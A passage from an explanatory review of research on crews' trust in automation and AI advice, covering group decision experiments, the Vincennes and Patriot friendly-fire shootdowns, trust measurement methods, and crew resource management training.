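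In the chat logs, some groups opened with the algorithm's prediction, and some members cited it to support their own view. Others used it to settle arguments, as when one participant wrote "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". Using it as a tiebreaker is reasonable if the machine is more accurate than any one member and the members have judged independently. The algorithm may have been more accurate, since people in a pilot study got only 47.5% of these cases right without help. But the members had not judged independently, because they had all already seen its prediction.

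Groups sometimes overruled the algorithm, and when they were right to do so, they were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suggest that a group rejects the advice when one member has a strong opinion against it, and accepts it when everyone's opinion is weak. If so, a doubter's confidence matters as much as their evidence, which is a problem when a crew's most observant member is also its most junior and least confident.

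The 13 groups whose members differed most in how they judged defendants relied on the algorithm less than the other 79 did (60% versus 75%), but they were no more accurate. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into such a small, exploratory comparison.

### An AI that argues against the advice

One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, somebody who argues against the favoured option to test it. People often play this role half-heartedly because they don't believe what they are saying and worry about annoying their colleagues. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old.

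The experiment had 350 people in 120 groups, and the task was again to predict whether defendants would reoffend. This time each person made a private prediction, saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case with their group and gave a final answer. The majority answer became the group's decision. In some groups, a devil's advocate challenged either the AI's prediction or the view most members started with. It either posted three short objections at the start or joined in throughout and replied to what people wrote. The other groups had no devil's advocate.

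Of the four versions, only the one that argued against the AI throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. Its effect was 0.135 standard deviations, which for right-or-wrong answers is about seven percentage points, or about half a case more in every eight. The evidence is thin, because the p-value was 0.047 and the researchers compared all four versions with ordinary groups.

More importantly, no version significantly reduced over-reliance, measured by how often groups accepted wrong advice. The researchers had created a blind spot in the AI by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences from its training data, and it was right on only 37.5% of such cases in the experiment. The practice cases gave participants no hint of this. The devil's advocate helped mainly on the other cases. It was given the AI's prediction but not told how the AI had been trained,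 so it had no particular basis for objecting more strongly where the AI was weakest.

Members of the groups that became more accurate rated their performance lower than members of other groups rated theirs. They also found their teammates' information less useful, rating it 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues think the constant argument made people uncomfortable. The program also repeated itself, and some participants decided to ignore it. Strangers who won't meet again can tolerate this for an hour, but crew members who came to think less of one another might share less information on their next trip.

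### Discussion before or after the advice

The two reoffending experiments differed in many ways besides the order of the steps, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of order. Natali, Marconi and colleagues varied the order directly in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. Teams of four master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated AI whose answers the researchers had prepared. It was right on 13 puzzles (68%), including the first nine, so that the students would come to trust it before its first mistake.

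Every student first had a minute to answer each puzzle privately. "AI-first" teams then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to discuss it and decide. "Group-first" teams discussed the puzzle for a minute and agreed on an answer, then had another minute to look at the AI's answer and decide whether to change theirs.

AI-first teams finished with 79% of the puzzles right and group-first teams with 75%, but the AI-first teams had also started ahead. Before they saw the AI's advice, 58% of their private answers were right, compared with 50% for the group-first teams. The group-first teams improved more, by 25 percentage points against 21, so the final scores don't show that seeing the advice first is better.

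The group-first teams relied on the AI less. They were less likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. Their earlier commitment as a team could explain this, but they also had only half as long to consider the advice, so the study cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of time.

In Natali and colleagues' own counts for the group-first teams, the AI's advice removed more errors than discussion did. Combining private answers by confidence gave 38 errors in total, discussion reduced them to 32, and the minute with the AI's advice reduced them to 19. They nevertheless conclude that discussion with peers is still the strongest boost to performance. Students working alone with the AI reached 69%, so teams seemed to gain something from having several members, but the comparison rests on very few teams. The methods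 section describes six, while the error totals and averages imply seven, four of them group-first. One strong team could account for the whole difference between the two orders.

### Quiz teams that seldom gave up a right answer

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found almost no over-reliance in two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round, the teams took turns choosing two AI teammates from a pool of systems with uninformative nicknames, so they had to learn from experience which ones were good.

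On the questions teams answered together, the players first conferred and answered without the AIs. They then saw both AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer that counted. The first answer was correct 43% of the time and the final one 82%. An AI picked at random from the team's two would have been right 59% of the time. At least one of the two was right 78% of the time, so the teams did better than they could have by picking the better AI on each question.

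Gor and colleagues report that teams abandoned a correct answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time and failed to replace a wrong answer with an AI's correct one 3.9% of the time. Recording each team's first answer made it possible to count these errors. It may also have prevented some of them, because a team that has just debated and chosen "nitrogen" has reasons ready when an AI proposes "carbon".

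Agreement could still mislead teams. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team rejected the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Committing to an answer first helps a team keep a correct answer, but it can also lead a team with a wrong answer to stop questioning it once one AI agrees.

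The tournament also tested whether teams would let a machine act without checking it. On some questions, players and AIs raced to answer first, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and its chance to try again. A team could "mute" an AI for the rest of a game. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. But 73% of the muting came later than the ideal moment, when the AI might already have lost the team points. Another 18% came too early, by an average of about ten questions out of 20. A crew deciding whether to disengage an autopilot has a similar problem, because it finds out that it waited too long only after the error it wanted to avoid has happened.

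### Why the experiments disagree

The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. The 68% for groups judging defendants includes every case in which they ended up agreeing with a wrong prediction, even if they would have made the same mistake alone. The 1.7% for quiz teams includes only cases in which they first had the right answer. In about half of the cases, the quiz players had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. The AI was right in 73% of those cases. So roughly one in eight final answers was a wrong AI answer that an unsure team had accepted, and none of these are included in the 1.7%.

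The remaining difference probably owes most to the task. The table sets the experiments side by side, using the 2023 experiment for reoffending.

| | Reoffending | Logic puzzles | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Two | Four | Unlimited |
| Correct without the AI | 47.5% | 50% to 58% | 43% |
| AI correct | 57% | 68% | 59% for either AI, 78% for at least one |
| Final answer correct | 58% | 75% to 79% | 82% |
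| Participants | Online workers | Master's students | Experienced quiz players |

People who judged defendants did no better than chance without an algorithm, and about as well as the algorithm when they had its help. In quizzes and many logic puzzles, people can often recognise a correct answer they couldn't produce themselves, because they can check it against the clues. But nothing in a defendant's profile proves that a prediction is right, so a group that discusses the prediction for longer may only become more confident in it.

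Expertise helps people recognise a good answer, but the best players were not the best at using the AIs. One strong team rejected too much good advice, and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. Teams of middling skill made the fewest mistakes of both kinds. Practice with the particular machines also helped. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one in 27% of cases at the start of the tournament and 75% by the end.

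Incentives differed too, although money is unlikely to be the main reason. The online workers in the 2023 experiment could earn at most $2.40 in bonuses, while the best quiz teams in each tournament shared prizes of $50 to $150. The quiz players mostly wanted to beat the people they were playing in front of, and they saw the consequences of a bad decision immediately. Task, expertise, feedback and motivation all differed at once, so these studies can't show how much each contributed.

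Like the quiz teams, trained crews know their subject, talk aloud under time pressure and use the same machines repeatedly. But quiz players learn within minutes whether they were right to trust a machine, while a ship's crew may follow an autopilot for years without learning how close it came to an error. The people judging defendants were anonymous strangers, so they are a poor model of a crew, but like an officer judging whether a distant aircraft is hostile, they could not check the answer before acting. None of the experiments put one member in command of the others, so the best evidence about rank comes from accidents.

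### USS Vincennes: a correct display and a wrong report

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing inside its assigned airway on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, had tracked the airliner correctly throughout, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

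The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. Captain Rogers decided to fire seven minutes after the first radar contact, and he had less than a minute to make that decision.

The crew's first mistake was misidentifying the airliner. A sailor who checked aircraft transponders received a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, so he announced an F-14. The airliner was sending a different, civilian code. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the sailor's equipment kept listening at the distance of the airfield unless he changed the setting by hand. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre questioned the F-14 label.

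The second mistake came shortly before Rogers decided to fire, when the sailor serving as tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. His own console would have shown it climbing. Medical specialists consulted by the investigators suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led him to misread the data.

#### How the report reached the captain

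The coordinator's reports went to the officer who advised Rogers on air defence. He passed them on without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the aircraft's altitude. He explained that he had worked with these people, found them reliable and "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers was watching the gunboats on large screens that could not show altitude as it changed. He did not normally read a console because he considered the operators better trained to do so, and he had great confidence in his adviser.

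Everyone in this chain trusted the next person for good reasons. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not establish that they had reached this view independently, so the four should not be counted as separate witnesses. No one had formed a private judgement by reading the altitude before listening to the reports.

Rogers had also moved his most experienced air-defence officer from air-warfare coordinator to the seat beside him, and a less experienced officer had taken over as coordinator. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, concluded that this had effectively removed a double check on information from the operators.

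Two senior officers deferred to a false report from a junior, who was shouting by the end, because they thought he could see the data better than they could. This fits poorly with the usual account of authority gradients, in which juniors are too timid to correct a senior. The officer who suggested that the aircraft might be commercial is closer to that pattern, but the suggestion may have failed simply because most of the team considered the question settled.

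Senior commanders disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the adviser's last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and was close enough to attack from its true altitude. Crowe also argued that a captain in battle can't check all the data and has to rely on the team, but he recommended that the adviser or the air-warfare coordinator confirm important reports, such as a change in altitude. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would modify its displays and give operators psychological tests, and that nobody would face discipline.

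### Patriot: a wrong classification and no second source

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system wrongly classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The screen showed it heading straight for the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

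The crew queried the aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, but got no reply. The British inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only through a radio link with a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

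The inquiry found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered general types of threat but not how to spot a false alarm. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because the designers had based them on missiles worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The crew followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

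There were other mistakes like this one. A Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C on 2 April and killed its pilot, FlightGlobal reported, and a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted it.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use Patriot and Aegis to show that organisations can build different attitudes to machines into their training and procedures. They describe the Army's approach to Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's approach to Aegis as biased towards the human. They treat the Patriot case as a commission error.

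Both labels need qualification. The Patriot crew over-relied on the machine by accepting a wrong classification. But a commission error in the strict sense requires other information that contradicts the machine, and the British inquiry's summary mentions none that the crew had and ignored. The silent transponder seemed to confirm the threat. On the Vincennes, the contradicting information was on the adviser's own console. He never looked at it, so he doesn't seem to have distrusted the machine. He trusted his colleagues and therefore under-relied on a machine that was right.

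Anyone on the Vincennes could have exposed the false report by reading the altitude aloud from a console. In the Patriot battery, a second person reading the same screen would have seen the same missile symbol, and discussion could have made the crew more confident without giving them any new information. They needed a source outside the battery, or more time. The inquiry judged that if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the same delay could have been fatal if the missile had been real, and their training had prepared them for that danger.

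## Measuring trust in a crew

The air-defence adviser on the Vincennes told investigators after the shootdown why he had not doubted his colleagues. To correct its trust before an accident, a crew has to measure that trust while the machine still seems to be working. Researchers have tried to measure trust with questionnaires, records of how people use the machine, speech, signals from the eyes and body, and patterns in what the whole crew does. Researchers ask people about trust directly only in questionnaires. They infer it from the other measures and usually check the inference against a questionnaire, so any fault in the questionnaire carries over to those measures.

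### What questionnaires pick up

In one widely used questionnaire, people rate twelve statements, such as "the system is deceptive" and "I can trust the system", from 1 to 7. Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023) report in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle Simulator* that when seven soldiers answered it repeatedly in an armoured-vehicle simulator, their ratings of the negative statements were unrelated to their ratings of the positive ones (a correlation of −0.02). An average of all twelve ratings could therefore give the same middling score to a soldier with strong reasons both to trust and to doubt the system and to a soldier with no opinion. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, also found that trust scales measure two different things, so scores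 from different scales may not be comparable.

Crowell and colleagues checked that answers were correlated before averaging them. This is good practice, but it can discard useful information. On a questionnaire about human teammates, they dropped the statement "some people hold back relevant information in this team" because answers to it did not follow the other answers about cooperation. On the Royal Majesty, nobody told the master about the lights the lookouts had seen, so a crew might want to examine answers to that statement separately.

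A questionnaire is sensitive if its score changes when people's trust changes. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario, and found all three equally sensitive. A single question would suit crews, who can't often stop work to complete a long questionnaire. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) examined sensitivity in teams of people and machines, because surveys written for human colleagues or for automation may miss what is particular to such teams. A correction to this paper appeared in the same proceedings volume, so anyone using its results should check both.

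Sensitivity alone doesn't make a trust rating valid. The rating may fall after a breakdown because people are annoyed or overworked, even if their expectations of the machine haven't changed.

### One question after each phase

*Team and Individual Trust Progression for Human-Autonomy Teaming* tracked trust through a Minecraft mission with single-question ratings. The 66 participants, from a university and the surrounding community, worked in 22 teams of three. In each team, two operators each supervised a robotic combat vehicle, and the third member coordinated. Researchers secretly performed the vehicles' autonomous functions. After each of six phases, which lasted 12 to 16 minutes, the operators rated from 1 to 7 how far they could rely on their vehicle, on each teammate and on "my team".

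A scripted breakdown immobilised one vehicle in phase 3, and another left a vehicle almost blind in phase 6. The table shows the average ratings from the 44 operators.

| Phase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can rely on my" vehicle | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| "I can rely on my team" | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

Trust in the vehicle fell in phase 3 and had recovered by phase 5, while trust in the team did not change significantly. A researcher who asked only about the team would have missed the breakdown. The study suggests that trust in a team is more than the sum of trust in its members, but the operators may also have taken "my team" to mean only the people. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) models the relationship between the two kinds of trust.

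The first operators' trust in their own vehicles fell further than the second operators' (from 6.14 to 4.95, against 6.45 to 5.64), even though the immobilised vehicle belonged to the second operator in 18 of the 22 teams. The first operator usually had a working vehicle that had to rescue the other one. Ratings of "my vehicle" must therefore have reflected something besides that vehicle's own reliability, perhaps the extra work. The first operators' ratings also became more varied, with the standard deviation rising from 1.13 to 2.06, so the breakdown affected some of them much more than others.

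### From several ratings to one

A crew's average trust score can hide differences between its members. In one scenario reported by Crowell and colleagues, the seven soldiers' trust in their automated systems, on a scale from 0 to 5, was 1.0, 2.3, 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.7 and 4.8. The mean of 2.9 suggests a crew with moderate trust, but the standard deviation is 1.17, and the lowest score belonged to the participant whom Crowell and colleagues identify as the commander.

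An agreement index compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected if people answered at random. A common version is

agreement = 1 − s² / v

where s² is the variance of the crew's ratings and v is the variance of random ones. It is 1 if everyone gives the same rating and 0 if the ratings are as scattered as random answers. Random answers spread evenly from 0 to 5 have a variance of 25/12, or 2.08. The soldiers' variance was 1.37, so their agreement was 1 − 1.37/2.08 = 0.34. Researchers often want at least 0.7 before they treat the mean as the trust of the group.

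Which number to use depends on how the crew makes decisions. If the commander decides whether to switch a system on, the commander's 1.0 matters most. If any member can veto its use, the lowest score matters most. If one person is alone on watch, the crew's reliance depends on that person's trust, even if everyone else is sceptical. The mean suits none of these cases, although it may help predict a majority vote when opinions are close together. Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush argue in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration* that researchers should study how widely trust varies within a team as well as its level.

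Combining ratings is hardest to justify when crew members have different machines or functions in mind. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, surveyed soldiers who tested prototype vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Four operated the crewed vehicles, and eight drove the robotic ones or fired their weapons. The robotic vehicles' drivers rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.57 out of 7, while the gunners rated it at 3.50. An average of about 2.5 would describe neither group and would hide that the drivers had more reason to care about how the vehicle moved.

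Researchers also need to study many crews to show that trust belongs to the crew rather than to its members, because they have to test whether trust is more similar within crews than between them. Most measures of "team trust" cover only part of it. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* points out that they usually record whether humans trust the machine, sometimes by asking about preference or satisfaction, and leave out the machine's estimate of the humans.

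### What people do with the machine

Logging how people use a machine doesn't interrupt them or depend on honest answers, but use depends on much besides trust. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators, each working alone, perform four simulated flight tasks at once in four trials of about five minutes. The aviators could hand any task to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. The researchers recorded when aviators turned the automation on unprompted, when they did so after a prompt, and how long they left it on.

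Neither general trust in technology nor trust reported after each trial predicted how much the aviators used the automation. They also used it about equally at both levels of reliability. They handed over tracking and resource management more often than communications, and accepted prompts more often when their workload was high. Their usage logs would therefore have been a misleading measure of trust, because heavy use could reflect a high workload.

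When people are asked about their trust may matter, because a rating given after a trial has to summarise several minutes in which trust may have changed. Hartzler, a defence researcher, reports an experiment in which people answered a new trust measure during the task. Behaviour indicating high trust was more common when reported trust was high.

In a crew, the log is also a weak measure of trust because it records that the autopilot was on but not who wanted it on. The Fort Carson soldiers instead did many tasks by hand. Three of the four robotic-vehicle crews still scored at least 600 out of 700 in live-fire gunnery, and the fourth, the least experienced, scored 299. A crew that barely trusts its automation can therefore still get good results, because it uses little of it.

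### What crews say

Brewer and colleagues transcribed four gunnery runs and counted the crews' words by category. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up 6% to 8% of speech in most runs but about 4% in the run with the lowest score. Such words average 2.7% of ordinary speech and writing.

This links language to performance rather than to trust, and four runs provide only weak evidence. Performance could also affect language, since a crew that spots fewer targets has less to say about seeing them. But listening to crews may help explain where an attitude came from. The gunners thought the vehicle's self-driving functions were a problem, although they did not use them. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the operators had influenced the gunners' view, which neither a log of the gunners' actions nor an average of their ratings could have revealed.

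### Seven soldiers and 300 variables

Crowell and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find signs of trust without asking people about it. They used data from an experiment on crew size and technology aids, in which soldiers operated a simulated crewed vehicle and two robotic ones. Six soldiers took part in the first week, and a seventh joined in the second. They completed 17 scenarios of about an hour each. The automation included target recognition, voice commands and a display of the vehicles' condition, so the soldiers were rating a set of aids rather than an AI teammate.

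The researchers compared about 300 measures with answers to three questionnaires. The table summarises the simpler measures. Its numbers are correlations, and "none" means no significant relationship.

| Measure | Trust in teammates | Trust in automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average heart rate | None (0.04) | 0.37 on one questionnaire, none on the other (−0.02) |
| Variability of heart rate | 0.22 | −0.30 on one questionnaire, none on the other (−0.23) |
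| Breathing rate | None (−0.21) | 0.31 and 0.53 |
| Number of words spoken | 0.20 | None |
| Positive emotional tone | −0.20 | None |
| Share of adjectives | None | −0.22 |
| Similar use of words such as "the" and "but" | 0.22, with cooperation only | None |
| Words of agreement, or "we" instead of "I" | None | None |
| Time taken to hit a target | None | None |

Crowell and colleagues predicted that soldiers who trusted their teammates would sound more positive, but they sounded more negative, perhaps because they felt free to complain. As predicted, soldiers who trusted the automation used fewer adjectives, possibly because they expected the shared map to inform their colleagues. The researchers also list friendly language among the measures that correlated with trust, although that correlation did not reach significance (p = 0.069).

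The heart rate figures need particular care because the text reports that heart rate fell as trust in teammates rose, while the accompanying table shows no relationship. The tables for two separate team trust scores are identical, so one is probably a copying error. The p-values also imply that the analysis treated about 80 answers from seven people as if they came from 80 people.

Brain and eye signals correlated much more strongly with trust in automation, with most correlations between 0.6 and 0.7. The researchers tested 287 body signals against each question, or more than 3,400 tests for the twelve-statement questionnaire. About 170 of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers used a far stricter one. Signals still correlated significantly with answers to four of the twelve statements about automation and two of six on another questionnaire.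 No individual signal correlated significantly with any answer about trust in teammates.

Even the surviving correlations may reflect lasting differences between soldiers rather than changes in their trust. In the six scenarios with published scores, one soldier's trust in the automation stayed between 1.0 and 1.9 and another's between 3.7 and 4.4. If people differ consistently in both brain activity and trust, a signal that only identifies the person will appear to predict trust. One statistical model separated wary from unwary soldiers perfectly, but Crowell and colleagues attribute this to unbalanced data and probable overfitting to the small sample. The speech analysis avoided confusing differences between soldiers with changes in trust by comparing each soldier with themselves, but its correlations of about 0.2 account for only about 4% of the variation. It also compared seven features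 of speech with about five trust scores, so one or two of its four significant results could be due to chance.

Measuring pairs of people may reveal more than measuring individuals. Changes in pupil size were more similar between soldiers operating the same vehicle (an average correlation of 0.25) than between soldiers in different vehicles (0.14). Pairs with more similar changes also rated the team's cohesion higher (a correlation of 0.23 across 203 pairs). But each soldier appears in many of those pairs, and when the researchers compared the 16 missions instead, the relationship was not significant. Soldiers in the same vehicle also respond to the same events, which could make their pupil changes similar whether or not they trust each other.

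### Distrust in the pattern of a team's work

In 2023, researchers using the remotely piloted aircraft test bed proposed a measure that looks for distrust in how team members' activities fit together. It has five steps:

1. Divide the work on each target into three phases: information, negotiation and feedback.
2. Draw a diagram of each person's actions, decisions and knowledge in every phase.
3. Overlay the diagrams to find where two people's work overlaps, such as the photographer taking a picture while the pilot climbs. These are the points where a remark or an action could spread distrust.
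4. Match each action to data the simulator already records, so that a computer can tell what everyone is doing every second.
5. Calculate how much the combined activity of each pair reveals about the state of the whole team.

The last step uses mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a pair's activity x and the team's state y, it is

I = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

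where p is how often each state, or combination of states, occurs. Suppose the team is "busy" half the time and "waiting" half the time, and so is the pair. If the two always match, the pair carries 1 bit of information about the team. If they match 75% of the time, it carries 0.19 bits, and if they match half the time, none.

The researchers expected pairs to carry less information after someone had spread distrust, and they illustrated this with two teams. In one team, the photographer-navigator pair carried much less information in a mission after distrust had spread than in a mission before it, while the pilot-navigator pair carried more. In the other team, the navigator spread distrust to the human photographer during a mission, and the information that pair carried dropped partway through.

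Two single-team illustrations can't show that distrust caused the changes, because no comparison team flew the same missions without distrust. A photographer with more practice may plan ahead and need the navigator less, and a different set of targets could have the same effect. The changes could also come from the calculation itself. The team's state includes what all three members do, so if the pilot starts manoeuvring more, the photographer and navigator can account for less of the total without changing their own behaviour. Mutual information also has no direction, so it doesn't show who influenced whom.

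The method is promising for crews because it needs no extra sensors or questions and covers relations between people. Testing it would require many teams, some of which experience an equally disruptive event unrelated to trust, such as a storm or a new route.

### Comparing trust with the machine's record

Measuring whether trust is calibrated requires both one of these measures and a record of how well the machine performed. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, the scenario with an unreliable robot ended with trust at 73.2 and task success at 33.4%. If both figures are on a scale of 100, trust was about 40 points too high. This gap is only approximate, because task success depends on the whole team and calibration depends on the robot's own reliability.

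Each crew member's error needs to be calculated before averaging across the crew. In the earlier example, the crew's mean trust matched the system's reliability, but its members were still off by 0.27 on average. This calculation only works if members estimate how often the machine will be right, because a rating of 5 out of 7 for "I can rely on my vehicle" doesn't correspond to any particular reliability.

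Over-reliance is harder to measure on an accurate system because the crew sees few mistakes it could accept. A system that makes 200 recommendations and gets 99% right makes two mistakes. If the crew accepts both, the 95% confidence interval for how often it accepts mistakes runs from 16% to 100%. Researchers can introduce more mistakes in a simulator, but crews who expect them may behave differently.

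The US Army's measurement software shows what happens when researchers measure trust without the machine's record. *Trust Measurement in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Krausman, Neubauer and colleagues, 2022) proposed methods for measuring trust in crews with several people and machines. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes software based on these methods for researchers and commanders. The first version offered about 40 questionnaire options, tracked who was speaking on each radio channel, and sorted words into categories such as anger. It also drew the crew as a network and enlarged the people through whom most messages would pass, on the theory that information flows well only if others trust them. But a commander may be at the centre because of rank, whether or not anyone trusts what they say.

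The software showed high trust in green and low trust in red, so a crew that trusted the system too much would appear green. Neubauer and colleagues recognised this and suggested that red might later mean trust that is too high or too low. That change would require data on the system's performance, which they planned to add, along with modules for body signals, eye movements and facial expressions.

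### Whether any measure is ready for operations

Crews can use short questionnaires between missions, provided that someone compares the answers with the machine's record and looks at them individually. No measure can yet show a working crew, minute by minute, when its trust is misplaced. Neubauer and colleagues wrote that measures based on communication, physiology and facial expressions had "yet to be fully validated", and later results give little reason to change that judgement. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, describes a US defence programme that began in 2023 and includes developing standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons.

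Sensors also have to suit the crew. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes body sensors as unlikely to be available in teams formed at short notice, which have the least shared history to draw on.

An operational monitor would have to be very accurate because badly misplaced trust is probably uncommon. Suppose it occurs in 2% of five-minute periods, and a monitor detects 90% of those but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. Over 1,000 periods, the monitor would give 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so a crew would soon have good reason to ignore it.

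## Training and design that keep a crew's trust accurate

No monitor can yet alert a crew that its trust is misplaced, so crews depend on habits, training and equipment that help them notice it themselves. The best-established remedy is crew resource management (CRM), which airlines developed to deal with captains who didn't listen and junior crew members who didn't speak up. CRM affects trust in automation only indirectly, by making doubts about the machine more likely to reach someone who can act on them.

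### Crew resource management

*The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) traces crew resource management (CRM) in the United States to a 1979 NASA workshop. Researchers there attributed the human error in most airliner crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. The year before, a United Airlines aircraft had crashed after running out of fuel. The NTSB faulted the captain for not accepting input from junior crew members, and the flight engineer for not being assertive enough.

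United Airlines began the first comprehensive American course in crew resource management in 1981. It borrowed heavily from management training and had pilots diagnose their own managerial styles. Many early courses used games unrelated to flying, such as choosing supplies after getting lost on the Moon, and some pilots dismissed the training as "charm school". Later courses concentrated on what crews do in the cockpit, and in the 1990s several airlines added lessons on automation. Pilots learned to verify and acknowledge changes to the flight computer's programming, and to fly by hand instead of reprogramming the computer when they were busy.

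Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe a habit of challenge and response called "verbalize, verify, monitor" in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. A pilot who wants to change the autopilot's mode says so first. The other pilot checks that the change fits the crew's goal and answers. The first pilot then makes the change, and both watch whether the aircraft does what they expected. Airbus and Boeing both recommend announcing mode changes, according to a working group advising the FAA, but the pilot flying on Asiana 214 did not do so.

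In the earlier formula for a second check, CRM mainly raises q, the chance that a crew member who notices a problem speaks up and the other acts on it. It has less effect on ρ, the correlation between what the two people miss. Suppose each misses 31% of errors and ρ is 0.5. Raising q from 0.5 to 1 lowers the crew's misses from 26% to 20%. Nobody can speak up about the remaining 20%, because neither person has noticed them. Lowering ρ to 0 as well would halve that to 10%, but the two people would have to look at different things.

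### Whether CRM works

Pilots generally like crew resource management (CRM) training, and it changes what they do. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (2008), a meta-analysis, found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Whether CRM training prevents accidents is much harder to establish. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 published evaluations and described the training's true impact as still undetermined. Helmreich and colleagues argue that accident rates will never settle the question, because accidents are too rare and courses differ too much.

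*An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) analysed 238 serious US Navy and Marine Corps mishaps from 1997 to 2007. About 69% involved at least one failure of crew resource management (CRM), and the mishap rate did not change significantly over the period. This is weaker evidence against CRM training than it may seem, because the Navy had introduced the training in the late 1980s and required it of every aviator, which left no untrained group for comparison. If the training had already cut the mishap rate before 1997, the rate would be expected to stay steady afterwards. Also, with only about 22 mishaps a year, it would take about eight years of data before a 20% reduction and eight years after it to have even a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

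In the Navy's results on attitudes, aviators tended to think they were as effective in an emergency as in normal flight, although they recognised that stress made other people less effective. This is worrying for crews that rely on mutual checking, because someone with that belief will be least inclined to ask for a check in an emergency, when they most need one.

Helmreich and colleagues also found that acceptance of CRM's basic ideas declined over several years, even with refresher courses, and that a small group of pilots at every airline rejected them. Courses worked less well when an airline bought them from elsewhere, especially from another country. Pilots from cultures that defer strongly to leaders or prefer clear rules tended to question automation less, while pilots from cultures where these traits are weaker were more willing to disengage it. A course written to make American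 pilots follow procedures could therefore miss the main problem at an airline whose pilots already rely on the autopilot too readily.

### NASA's proposal for automated teammates

Shively and colleagues want to extend crew resource management (CRM) to machines that suggest actions and monitor the crew. They want to fix automation that can't explain its advice or use what the crew knows. Their proposal relies on two-way communication and "working agreements", which set out in advance who does what and under which conditions. A pilot could tell the machine which airport has a good hospital nearby, and the machine could report how confident it is in its advice. One agreement might have the machine follow a route by itself until it detects a hazard, then require it to ask the pilot whether to continue.

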